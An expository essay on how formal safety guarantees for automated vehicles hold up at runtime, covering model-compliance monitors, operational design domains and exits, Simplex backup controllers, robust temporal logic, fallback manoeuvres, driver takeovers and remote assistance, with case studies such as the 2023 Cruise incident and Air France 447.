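The prediction monitor protects less here than it may seem to. Suppose the invariant is that the car could still stop by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the monitor allows for braking as weak as 3 until the next reading. The monitor then requires only about one extra metre, because it covers just a tenth of a second. After that, the argument again relies on the fail-safe action working as modelled. To cover a road that stays slippery, the engineers have to include the weaker braking in the proof.

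*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, a later paper by Mitsch and Platzer (2018), makes this dependence explicit. It proves that a backup action can preserve the invariant after a deviation if the action starts at the last state before the deviation and the physics follows the model from then on. The car on the slippery road meets neither condition.

### Checking with imperfect sensors

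The same paper extends the method to quantities that sensors measure imprecisely or not at all. For example, a car can only infer the deceleration it achieves afterwards, from the change in speed. The monitor therefore checks whether any set of true values within the known sensor error could explain the measurements.

This makes small deviations harder to detect. Suppose the speed sensor in the braking example can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The true speed should fall by at least 0.6 between readings, but errors in the two readings could hide up to 0.4 of that. The monitor therefore has to accept any measured fall of 0.2 or more. A steady fall of 0.3 passes every time, even though the brakes are half as strong as the model requires.

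Keeping a history solves this problem. After two intervals, the speed should have fallen by 1.2. Sensor error can still account for only 0.4, so the measured fall should be at least 0.8. It is 0.6, so the monitor raises an alarm after 0.2 seconds. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor does this without storing every reading, by keeping a range of possible true values and narrowing it with each measurement. In their illustration, one aircraft measures the constant speed of another. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings misses a gradual drift until there is one large jump, while the version with a history detects the drift itself.

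The guarantee then also requires the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true value within the sensor error, because the monitor establishes only that at least one explanation of the sensor readings fits the model. In simulations of the water tank with sensor error, about 6 per cent of the steps that the monitor accepted did not follow the model. The controller's margin must be large enough to cover these deviations.

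All of this assumes that the sensors work and that their error limits are correct. That assumption could fail when the check matters, for example on ice, if a car estimates its speed from its wheels. If the wheels lock, the sensors indicate that the car has almost stopped while it is still sliding. The monitor would register very strong braking and accept it, because the model sets only a minimum for braking.

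### Deriving the assumptions to monitor

ModelPlex starts from a complete model of the physics, but engineers often can't write one for a street full of other drivers. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) distinguishes three levels of ignorance. Engineers may know the form of a model but not its parameters, such as the exact grip of a tyre. They may know which quantities matter but not how they change. Or they may not know which objects and quantities are present.

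For the last two, Seshia proposes working backwards from the system. Given the controller, a description of what its sensors can report, and a safety specification φ, an algorithm should find an assumption Ψ such that

if Ψ holds, the system meets φ

in every environment consistent with the sensor description. Since the environment's variables are unknown, Ψ may refer only to things the system has access to, namely its own state, its sensor readings and its commands. Ψ should also be cheap to check, restrict the environment as little as possible, and fail early enough for the system to respond.

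The safety specification may need to change too. A car can't monitor a requirement about its distance from every object, because some objects are outside its sensors' view. Seshia replaces this requirement with one about the objects the car can detect over the next few seconds. The replacement is valid only if meeting it also guarantees that the original is met over that period.

His example is an automated car travelling at 20 metres per second past a line of slower cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. He assumes that it can brake to a stop in 40 metres, which he says takes two seconds. Only the two nearest cars are within that distance. He concludes from the lane width that the automated car is safe if the nearest car drifts sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next at less than 0.5. The automated car can check both limits from its sensor readings every few milliseconds.

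However, a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes four seconds to stop in 40 metres at constant deceleration. Two seconds is the time it takes to cover that distance without braking. A check over the full four seconds would have to be stricter, since a car drifting at 0.4 metres per second moves 0.8 metres in two seconds but 1.6 in four. Seshia also gives a typical braking distance of 24 to 48 metres, depending on the road surface, so the third car could matter on a poor surface. The derived assumption limits what other drivers do, but it relies on the car's own brakes working as described. Errors in the description of the system therefore carry over into the conditions that the monitor checks.

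Seshia's requirement for an early warning would rule out the late alarm in the braking example. The assumption "full braking gives at least 6 metres per second squared" fails two seconds before the collision, which is too late to help because the car is already braking as hard as it can. A useful assumption would have to fail while the obstacle is still at least 67 metres away. If the car cannot measure the grip of the road ahead, no algorithm can derive such an assumption from its readings, and the engineers have to add a sensor or make the car drive more slowly.

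Seshia worked out the limits in his example by hand, which he calls tedious. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which introduced the idea, reports that automatic extraction works in simple cases but needs more research to become practical. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues infer assumptions automatically for models of physical systems. They tested their method on a set of Lockheed Martin models and part of a satellite's control system. They found a trade-off between assumptions that reliably guarantee safety and assumptions that are informative. For example, assuming that a car never exceeds walking pace would make many safety properties easy to guarantee, but would exclude nearly all driving.

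Perception networks need a similar approach, because engineers can't realistically prove what a large network will output in every scene. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the network as an unknown component. The method analyses the controller and the vehicle's motion to find the weakest condition on the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe, and a monitor checks that condition during operation.

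### When the world model is learned

A learned world model is usually a neural network trained to predict what will happen after an action, and it may contain no equation from which a prover could derive a check. Engineers can still compare its predictions with later measurements, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety.

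One reason is that the system uses the model to choose its actions, so it tends to choose actions for which the model is too optimistic. Suppose a planner compares 100 manoeuvres that would all leave the same gap to an obstacle. The errors in its model's predictions are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the planner picks the manoeuvre with the largest predicted gap, that prediction will be about 2.5 metres too large on average. A test on randomly chosen manoeuvres would show no bias.

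Wang and colleagues also note that errors can accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead, and that its internal state may leave out facts that matter for safety. In their hypothetical example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and predicts a clear path. Until the obstacle reappears, the sensor readings may not reveal the mistake.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes continuously checking a learned model against the environment. The system would estimate the model's error separately for different situations and use these estimates to decide where it can trust its guarantees. For instance, a warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark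 the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

This is a research agenda and has not been demonstrated as a whole. According to Delgrange, earlier work has produced learned models with measurable error, but current error estimates are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the system has explored every state. Neither assumption holds for a robot that changes its route. Other methods guarantee that each new policy is no worse than the old one. They work in small settings with data collected beforehand, but they need a lot of data and don't scale to more general settings.

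A different approach is to have a language model write the world model as a program, which engineers can read and test. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program only if it runs on a set of test cases without breaking declared rules. They compared the accepted programs with three simple simulated worlds whose true rules they knew. The programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model predicting one step at a time made at least one error in every run.

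However, "verified" here means that the program obeys the declared rules, not that it matches the real environment. A braking program could satisfy the rule that speed never becomes negative and still assume twice the available grip. When a small language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch. Schwoebel and colleagues could detect these errors only because they had the environment's true rules for comparison, which a warehouse robot lacks.

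### Why agreement so far is not enough

A compliance monitor can check only steps that have already happened. If 10,000 hard stops have all matched the model, the chance of a mismatch at the next one is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This is far weaker than the proof's guarantee that the car always stops in time. It also assumes that the next stop is like a random draw from the same conditions, so 10,000 gentle stops would provide almost no evidence about the limit of the brakes.

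The monitor also can't check variables that it doesn't measure. ModelPlex's theorem allows quantities outside the model, such as the temperature of the water in the tank, to change freely because the proof doesn't depend on them. This is reasonable for water temperature, but the monitor also ignores anything the engineers left out by mistake, such as a cyclist crossing the road or a police officer's order to stop.

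## What does the guarantee say once the domain has been left?

The engineers have promised nothing about what happens outside the operating domain. Their guarantee is a conditional statement, which is logically true whenever its condition is false, whatever the outcome. Neither the example vehicle's crash in heavy rain nor its timely stop on damp asphalt is therefore evidence for or against the proof.

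### Void or violated

The guarantee does not cover the crash in the rain, because conditions had left the domain D. The crash on dry gravel violates it, because conditions were still inside D. Neither crash invalidates the proof about the model, but the gravel crash refutes the further claim that the model is accurate enough throughout D.

A conditional about a whole trip needs careful wording. Engineers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for stating what must happen over time, in which □p means that p holds at every moment. A typical specification is

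□p ⇒ □q

For the example vehicle, the guarantee could be that if the road is always dry, the vehicle always stays clear of obstacles. Tabuada and Neider (2015) point out in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* that once the assumption fails, the system "can behave arbitrarily". According to *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019), a single violation of the assumption is enough to satisfy the whole formula.

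The formula also ignores the order of events. Suppose the vehicle hits an obstacle on a dry road at noon and it starts to rain at one o'clock. The road was not always dry, so the trip satisfies the formula despite the crash. A better specification requires q at each moment if p has held at every moment so far. The noon crash violates this specification, which requires nothing once the rain begins.

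Under this wording, the guarantee does not resume automatically when the road dries. By then the vehicle might be travelling at 72 km/h with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, a state the proof does not cover. The engineers have to show that the vehicle is back in a covered state before they can rely on the proof again.

### Can a developer escape blame with a narrow domain?

A developer could declare a domain of straight, dry, empty roads, prove an impressive bound, and dismiss every crash as outside the domain. This would be logically consistent, but Hawkins starts from the principle that developers must assure a road vehicle's safety under all conditions, even if the vehicle can drive itself safely only in some of them.

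A developer also cannot void a guarantee just by calling an event far-fetched. In October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then hit the pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) recounts that Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". But the robotaxi was driving at under 20 mph on a city street, and Koopman notes that the investigators did not mention environmental factors as contributing. A domain that lists roads, weather and light would not exclude such a street because of a surprising sequence of events on it.

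The better reply to the complaint is that a narrow domain is easier to leave, and someone can count the exits. Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, argue that an ODD limits what a safety case has to cover, but that completing the case means ensuring that the system will not exit the domain. They present four generic strategies for this. If some exits still happen, the developer can add their risk to the proved bound:

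total harm rate ≤ b + e × u × p + (harm after detected exits)

Here b is the proved bound per hour inside the domain, e is the number of exits per hour, u is the share of exits the system fails to detect, and p is the share of undetected exits that cause harm.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose b is 1 harm in 10⁸ hours. The vehicle leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours, misses 1 per cent of those exits, and causes harm in 10 per cent of the ones it misses. Undetected exits then contribute

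10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶

or one harm in a million hours, a hundred times the proved figure. Improving the proof tenfold would barely change the total, while halving the number of exits would nearly halve this part of it.

The same sum can show that a domain is too narrow. Suppose the developer excludes dusk and drizzle, which improves the bound tenfold, to 1 in 10⁹ hours, but means that the vehicle leaves its domain every 200 hours. If the other shares stay the same, undetected exits cause five harms in a million hours, which makes the vehicle about five times more dangerous. To benefit from the narrower domain, the developer would have to prevent the extra exits, for instance by keeping the vehicle parked when drizzle is likely.

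Measuring these rates takes a lot of driving. A million hours would produce about 1,000 exits, of which ten would be undetected and one harmful. The vehicle's log omits the undetected ones, so engineers have to find them in other records, such as rain radar along the route. One harmful case is far too few to estimate p well. Engineers could estimate it faster by deliberately driving outside the domain on a test track with the monitor switched off, although a track won't reproduce everything on a public road.

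So the complaint is justified when a developer publishes only the proved bound. It is much weaker if the developer also publishes the exit rate and the evidence for the other two figures, although the total is then partly a statistical estimate and no longer proved.

### A second guarantee for a damaged vehicle

Engineers can reduce the time a vehicle spends without any guarantee by proving a weaker one that covers more circumstances. A domain normally assumes that the vehicle is working properly. If a sensor fails on a dry road, the example vehicle has left its domain, even though nothing outside the vehicle has changed.

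Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes adjusting the domain during operation to match what the vehicle can still do. The resulting restricted operational domain is a subset of the original ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes Colwell's example of a sensor failure that shortens the detection range. The vehicle can keep driving and may complete its trip, but on fewer roads or at lower speeds. Within these limits, the safety claim extends to a vehicle with a damaged sensor.

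Suppose a fault halves the example vehicle's sensor range to 25 metres. From 55 km/h it stops in 24.3 metres, so the engineers can prove a second guarantee for speeds up to 55 km/h. The vehicle still has to slow from 72 to 55 km/h safely. Its last full reading showed 50 metres of clear road, and it needs 38.6 metres to stop from 72 km/h, which leaves 11.4 metres, or 0.57 seconds, to detect the fault and command braking. If it takes longer, it may not be able to stop within those 50 metres.

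Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, summarise Colwell and his co-authors' process, in which health monitors report faults to a manager that determines the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle complies with them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell's team did not feed the restrictions into the driving software's own decisions, leaving that to future work. Nolte and colleagues consider that step essential, but add that a vehicle may also need a separate, faster fallback because tactical decisions can take seconds.

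*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, applies a similar idea to weakened brakes. The vehicle could reduce its maximum speed or keep a longer distance from other traffic to avoid stopping somewhere dangerous. They want it to find suitable limits in real time, but accept that it may have to stop if it finds none. Such limits carry a guarantee only if the engineers have proved beforehand that the limits are safe or that the procedure for calculating them is correct. The example vehicle's braking inequality would be enough for stationary obstacles, provided the vehicle can measure the deceleration its brakes can still achieve.

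A more cautious developer can limit the whole ODD to conditions in which the vehicle could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre after a failure, meaning the driving that brings it to a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* defines the domain this way. The example vehicle would then never exceed 55 km/h, even with perfect sensors. It would not have to change speed hurriedly after a fault, but its ordinary trips would be slower.

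Operators already distinguish several levels of damage. A technical report from Cruise (2024) lists five for its robotaxis. At the mildest level, the vehicle finishes its shift normally, and at the next, it completes the current trip, under stricter limits if necessary. At the remaining three, it pulls over, slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, or stops quickly in its lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that a faulty vehicle should not be classed simply as working or not working, because continuing at reduced capability requires different functions from stopping.

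### A backup controller that takes over in time

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a high-performance controller that they cannot verify. It combines this controller with a simpler, verified backup and a decision module that switches between them. The module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm, so the engineers need to know the states from which it can do so.

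*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set R contains the admissible states from which the backup can keep the system inside R from then on. A vehicle one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 72 km/h is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

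Because the decision module checks only at intervals, it has to switch slightly before the system reaches the edge of R. A common condition is to switch when

distance from the current state to the edge of R ≤ LΔ

where Δ is the time between checks and L is the fastest rate at which the state can change. For the example vehicle, the state consists of its speed v and its gap g to the obstacle. Write d(v) for the stopping distance and A for the vehicle's greatest acceleration. The unverified controller may stay in charge only if

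g − (v + AΔ)Δ > d(v + AΔ)

If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and A is 3 metres per second squared (another invented figure), the vehicle could reach 20.3 metres per second and travel about 2 metres before the next check. It would then need 39.6 metres to stop. The module therefore switches when the gap is 41.6 metres or less, which is 3 metres more than the vehicle's stopping distance from its current speed.

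The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same principle to aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Some engineers put most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Others don't assume in advance that the backup is safe. They simulate it during operation, and the system can always revert to the last trajectory that the simulation showed to be safe.

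Finding R is the difficult part. For some backup controllers it is an ellipsoid, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) writes as

xᵀPx < 1

Here x lists the state variables and P is a matrix that fixes the ellipsoid's shape. The decision module can check this with a few multiplications. For more complicated systems, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that quick checks are only as good as the mathematical certificates behind them, and can be very conservative. The backup interrupts harmless driving if engineers underestimate R, and may start too late if they overestimate it.

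Simplex is well suited to a learned controller that receives unfamiliar inputs. The decision module switches to the backup whenever the vehicle approaches the edge of R, whatever the reason, so it doesn't need to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the module still needs a correct measurement of the gap, and the backup relies on a world model.

On dry gravel, the module would wait until the gap had shrunk to 41.6 metres, although the vehicle would then need 60 metres to stop. If the main controller had not already braked, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 44 km/h, compared with 32 km/h if it had braked as soon as its sensors detected the obstacle. Because Simplex lets the main controller drive until the last moment that the backup's model allows, an error in that model does more harm. The engineers could calculate R for braking in heavy rain, at 3.5 metres per second squared. The backup's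 guarantee would then cover both rain and gravel, but the vehicle could drive no faster than about 61 km/h.

### Specifications that fail gradually

If an assumption fails only slightly, a small failure of the guarantee would be more acceptable than a total one. But *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), an account of software for driverless racing cars, reports that many algorithms fail completely when conditions slightly violate the assumptions of the ODD. For example, a motion planner with a hard rule that the gap must be at least 40 metres may find no permitted plan when a noisy sensor reads 39.9. With a soft constraint, the planner would penalise the short gap but still produce a plan.

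Tabuada and Neider aim to build this property into the specification. Their robust linear temporal logic distinguishes five degrees to which "always p" can hold. The implication "always p implies always q" is fully satisfied if the guarantee is violated no more severely than the assumption. In the table, ◇ means "at some moment".

| How the assumption p behaves | Strongest true formula | What the system must then achieve |
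|---|---|---|
| Always holds | □p | q always holds |
| Fails only finitely many times | ◇□p | q fails at most finitely many times |
| Holds and fails infinitely often | □◇p | q holds infinitely often |
| Holds only finitely many times | ◇p | q holds at least once |
| Never holds | None | Nothing |

Suppose p means that the road is dry and q means that the vehicle keeps its full braking distance from the car ahead. In ordinary LTL, one shower would release the vehicle from its obligation for the whole trip. In the robust version, if the showers eventually stop for good, the vehicle must eventually restore the distance and keep it. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) explains that even when a system does not fully satisfy the implication, the implication's truth value indicates which weaker guarantee follows from the assumption. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends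 the approach to systems with probabilistic behaviour.

The designer needs to provide only the formula. Tabuada and Neider contrast this with earlier approaches, such as one that compares how often the system and its environment violate their obligations but requires the designer to supply error functions. Checking a robust specification takes time exponential in the size of the formula, as it does for ordinary LTL, but the base of the exponential rises from two to five because there are five truth values instead of two.

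This notion of a small violation doesn't suit crashes. The logic treats one failure and a million failures alike, because both are finite. A vehicle that follows too closely can drop back, but hitting a pedestrian even once is the harm the specification was supposed to rule out. The logic also treats p as either true or false, so a damp road and a flooded one count equally as "not dry".

For irreversible harm, engineers need a bound on the size of the breach, and physics may not provide a gentle one. The example vehicle just avoids the obstacle if it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. Below that, with 40 metres left once the brakes engage, its impact speed is

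√(v² − 80a)

If the vehicle travelling at 72 km/h brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared, 2 per cent below the requirement, it hits the obstacle at about 10 km/h. At 4 metres per second squared, 20 per cent below, it hits the obstacle at 32 km/h. Impact speed rises fastest just below the requirement, so a safety margin is worth more here than a rule that the consequences should be in proportion to the shortfall.

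### Why stopping is not always safe

According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), the minimal risk condition is based on the idea that less motion means less risk. This is reasonable for collisions the vehicle would cause by driving into something. But a stationary vehicle can be hit from behind, stand on a level crossing, or block an ambulance. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the minimal risk condition is not necessarily the one with the least risk.

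The length of the stop also matters. Suppose a damaged vehicle could either reach a lay-by in two minutes or stop in its lane and wait 20 minutes for help. Stopping in the lane is safer only if driving on is more than ten times as dangerous per minute as waiting there. Driving on probably is that much more dangerous if the brakes have failed on a quiet street, but it may not be if one camera has failed on a motorway.

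*Automated vehicles* (2026) concludes that developers should probably exclude from the domain any road on which the vehicle couldn't stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive there. Otherwise, the stopping manoeuvre may work as designed and still leave the vehicle somewhere too risky. The alternatives are to let the vehicle keep driving with reduced capability, or to move it a little further to a better place.

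On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco moved forward again after hitting a pedestrian. Cruise released the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which it had hired. At about 9:29 pm, a human-driven Nissan struck the pedestrian at an intersection and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

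Exponent traced the second movement to a misclassified collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the vehicle. The vehicle would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it kept moving to find a place to stop. It halted only because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which put it into a degraded state. The software never recognised that a person was underneath.

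Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that Exponent relied on data from Cruise. The account of the dragging is easier to believe because it is damaging to Cruise. Exponent's view that the first impact may have been unavoidable warrants more caution. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the pedestrian had just landed in the lane, would have prevented contact, but the vehicle sent the command only 0.25 seconds before the impact.

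A collision triggered this fallback, and the vehicle may still have been inside its ODD. But the same manoeuvre could follow a domain exit, and the crash shows that a fallback has its own domain. Pulling over is safe only if the vehicle has located the people around it. Koopman recommends that, before moving after a collision, a vehicle establish the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, and wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the vehicle was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that clears the road quickly.

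The exit calculation should also include harm caused by fallbacks. In the illustration, the vehicle detects 990 of the 1,000 exits in a million hours, and then stops or hands over to a human. If one in 1,000 of these responses injures someone, detected exits cause about one harm in a million hours, the same as undetected exits. For this rate to fall to the proved figure of 1 in 10⁸ hours, no more than about one response in 100,000 could injure someone.

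## Can a human take over at the edge of the domain?

A vehicle that reaches the edge of its domain can hand over to a human instead of stopping. This is the normal plan at Level 3. The vehicle issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat, who may have been watching a film, has to start driving.

### What the vehicle owes the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for this handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, while the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

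For an exit the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway section, the regulation does not fix a number of seconds. The request must come early enough that, if the driver does nothing, the vehicle stops before it gets there. Two other rules turn this into a distance. The stopping manoeuvre may not normally begin until ten seconds after the request, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A vehicle that keeps its speed v for those ten seconds therefore needs at least

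d = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the vehicle covers 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 while braking, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, 201 metres would be enough.

Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings count as unplanned events, so the system only has to issue the takeover request when it detects them. If it detects heavy rain only once the vehicle is in it, and the driver does not respond, the vehicle could travel about half a kilometre outside its domain before it stops. The system must adapt its speed to the weather, which shortens this distance. Forecasting the exit would also help, but a five-second forecast covers only 181 metres at the original speed.

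If nobody responds, the warning must escalate within four seconds and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. After ten seconds, the vehicle can begin to stop, with its hazard lights on, in the least risky place it can reach. A vehicle that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. After a severe failure, the vehicle can begin to stop immediately. It must not move off again without manual input.

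The vehicle therefore has to cope without the driver, but the driver can still end its fallback. During a takeover request, the system switches off if the driver holds the wheel and appears attentive, which only requires looking mainly at the road ahead. Someone who looks up and grabs the wheel after four seconds is then driving at 130 km/h, even if they don't know what is in the next lane.

### What takeover experiments measure

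*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used driving simulators. The studies measured takeover time from the takeover request or a critical event, such as a stationary car appearing ahead, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

Comparisons between pairs of conditions within the same study, correlations across studies, and a statistical model combining the two approaches all gave the same main results. Drivers took over sooner on average when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

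Average takeover times in the earlier literature range from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown. Part of this range comes from how long drivers were given. In a review by Eriksson and Stanton that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers who had 3 seconds before the system reached its limit took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those who had 7 seconds took 3.04. A short takeover time may therefore show only that the experimenters left little time. According to another review, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, although drivers given 7 seconds took over in less than half that time on average.

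The average also hides the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together. For example, if takeover times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, about one driver in 370 would need more than ten seconds. If a handheld game raised the mean to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 2.5, about one in 23 would. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, likewise note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of their own data. They add that the meta-analysis measured how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it.

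Other simulator experiments measured later stages of the takeover. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) found that most of the heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off after 7 to 8 seconds, but took 12 to 15 seconds to first look at the mirror and speedometer. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to keep their lane steadily. The table converts these times into distances at 130 km/h, which was not necessarily the speed used in the experiments.

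| Stage of the takeover | Time (s) | Distance at 130 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|
| First intervention, average with a 7-second budget | 3.04 | 110 |
| Earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre | 10 | 361 |
| First look at mirror and speedometer | 12–15 | 433–542 |
| Steady lane keeping | 35–40 | 1,264–1,444 |

Systems hand over at the edge of their domain, where the road is more likely to be wet, narrowed by cones or missing its markings. A driver who is still weaving slightly 30 seconds after a handover may be safe on an empty motorway but not in these conditions.

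Drivers probably respond better in simulators than they would in daily use. Participants know that they are in an experiment about automated driving, and many get several takeover requests within an hour. An owner might get the first one after months of uneventful commuting.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people struggle to take over when automation fails. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator has to monitor a process that almost never goes wrong, and people cannot keep up that kind of attention for long. When it does go wrong, the operator has to use skills that have deteriorated through lack of practice. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, and Bainbridge noted that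 industrial plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

The crash of Air France flight 447 is a good test of these claims because the crew were professionals and had minutes rather than seconds to respond. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because its speed readings became inconsistent. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute,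 but the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training, for high altitude, in manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. This fits Bainbridge's argument about skill, although the pilots can't be said to have lost a skill they were never taught. The handover also made the aircraft harder to fly, because the pilots lost the usual protection against stalling along with the autopilot when the flight controls switched modes. Later the stall warning stopped when the measured speed was so low that the system rejected it as invalid, and returned when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

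Flight 447 shows that extra time alone may not be enough. The crew had more than four minutes, compared with the ten seconds a driver gets, but they never recognised the stall. One crash can't show how often people fail at taking over, though, and the BEA also recorded that other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

The same fault disabled the autopilot and misled the people who were supposed to take over. In a car, spray that blinds the camera can also make it hard for the driver to see. A safety case that multiplies the system's failure rate by the human's assumes that the two fail independently, which is least likely at the edge of the domain.

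### Systems that work outside their domain

The UN regulation at least requires that its systems cannot be switched on outside the roads they are meant for. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that the driver has to supervise at all times, had no such restriction. Tesla's manual described its steering function as intended for motorways and similar roads with controlled access, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that manufacturers restrict such features to the conditions they were designed for.

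At Level 2, a vehicle can leave its domain without issuing a takeover request, so the driver has to notice that it has left. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention, but did not confine the feature to the roads it was intended for.

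When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it listed 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to respond. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

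Drivers are responsible when they use a feature against its instructions, as Tesla has argued in its defence. But if the domain is set only in the manual, the driver has to enforce it, and a driver who trusts the car too much is unlikely to do that well. The car had a map and could have prevented the feature from starting on an ordinary street.

### One helper for many vehicles

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. When its software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request help from a remote assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The assistant normally does not steer or brake. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph.

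One remote assistant can serve many vehicles because each vehicle needs help only occasionally. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their vehicles request help, so the request rates below are invented.

If each vehicle in a fleet of 3,000 requests help once an hour and each answer takes one minute, an average of 3,000 / 60 = 50 agents are busy at a time. When requests are independent, the number of busy agents typically varies by about √50, or 7, so 70 agents are enough more than 99 per cent of the time.

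Now a blackout affects 800 of these vehicles, and each needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. Avoiding a queue would require 800 / 11, or about 73 agents, in addition to the 37 who serve the rest of the fleet, but only 33 others are available. They can give 33 answers a minute, so each vehicle gets one every 24 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes, spends one with an agent and waits for 13, so more than 400 vehicles are standing still at any moment.

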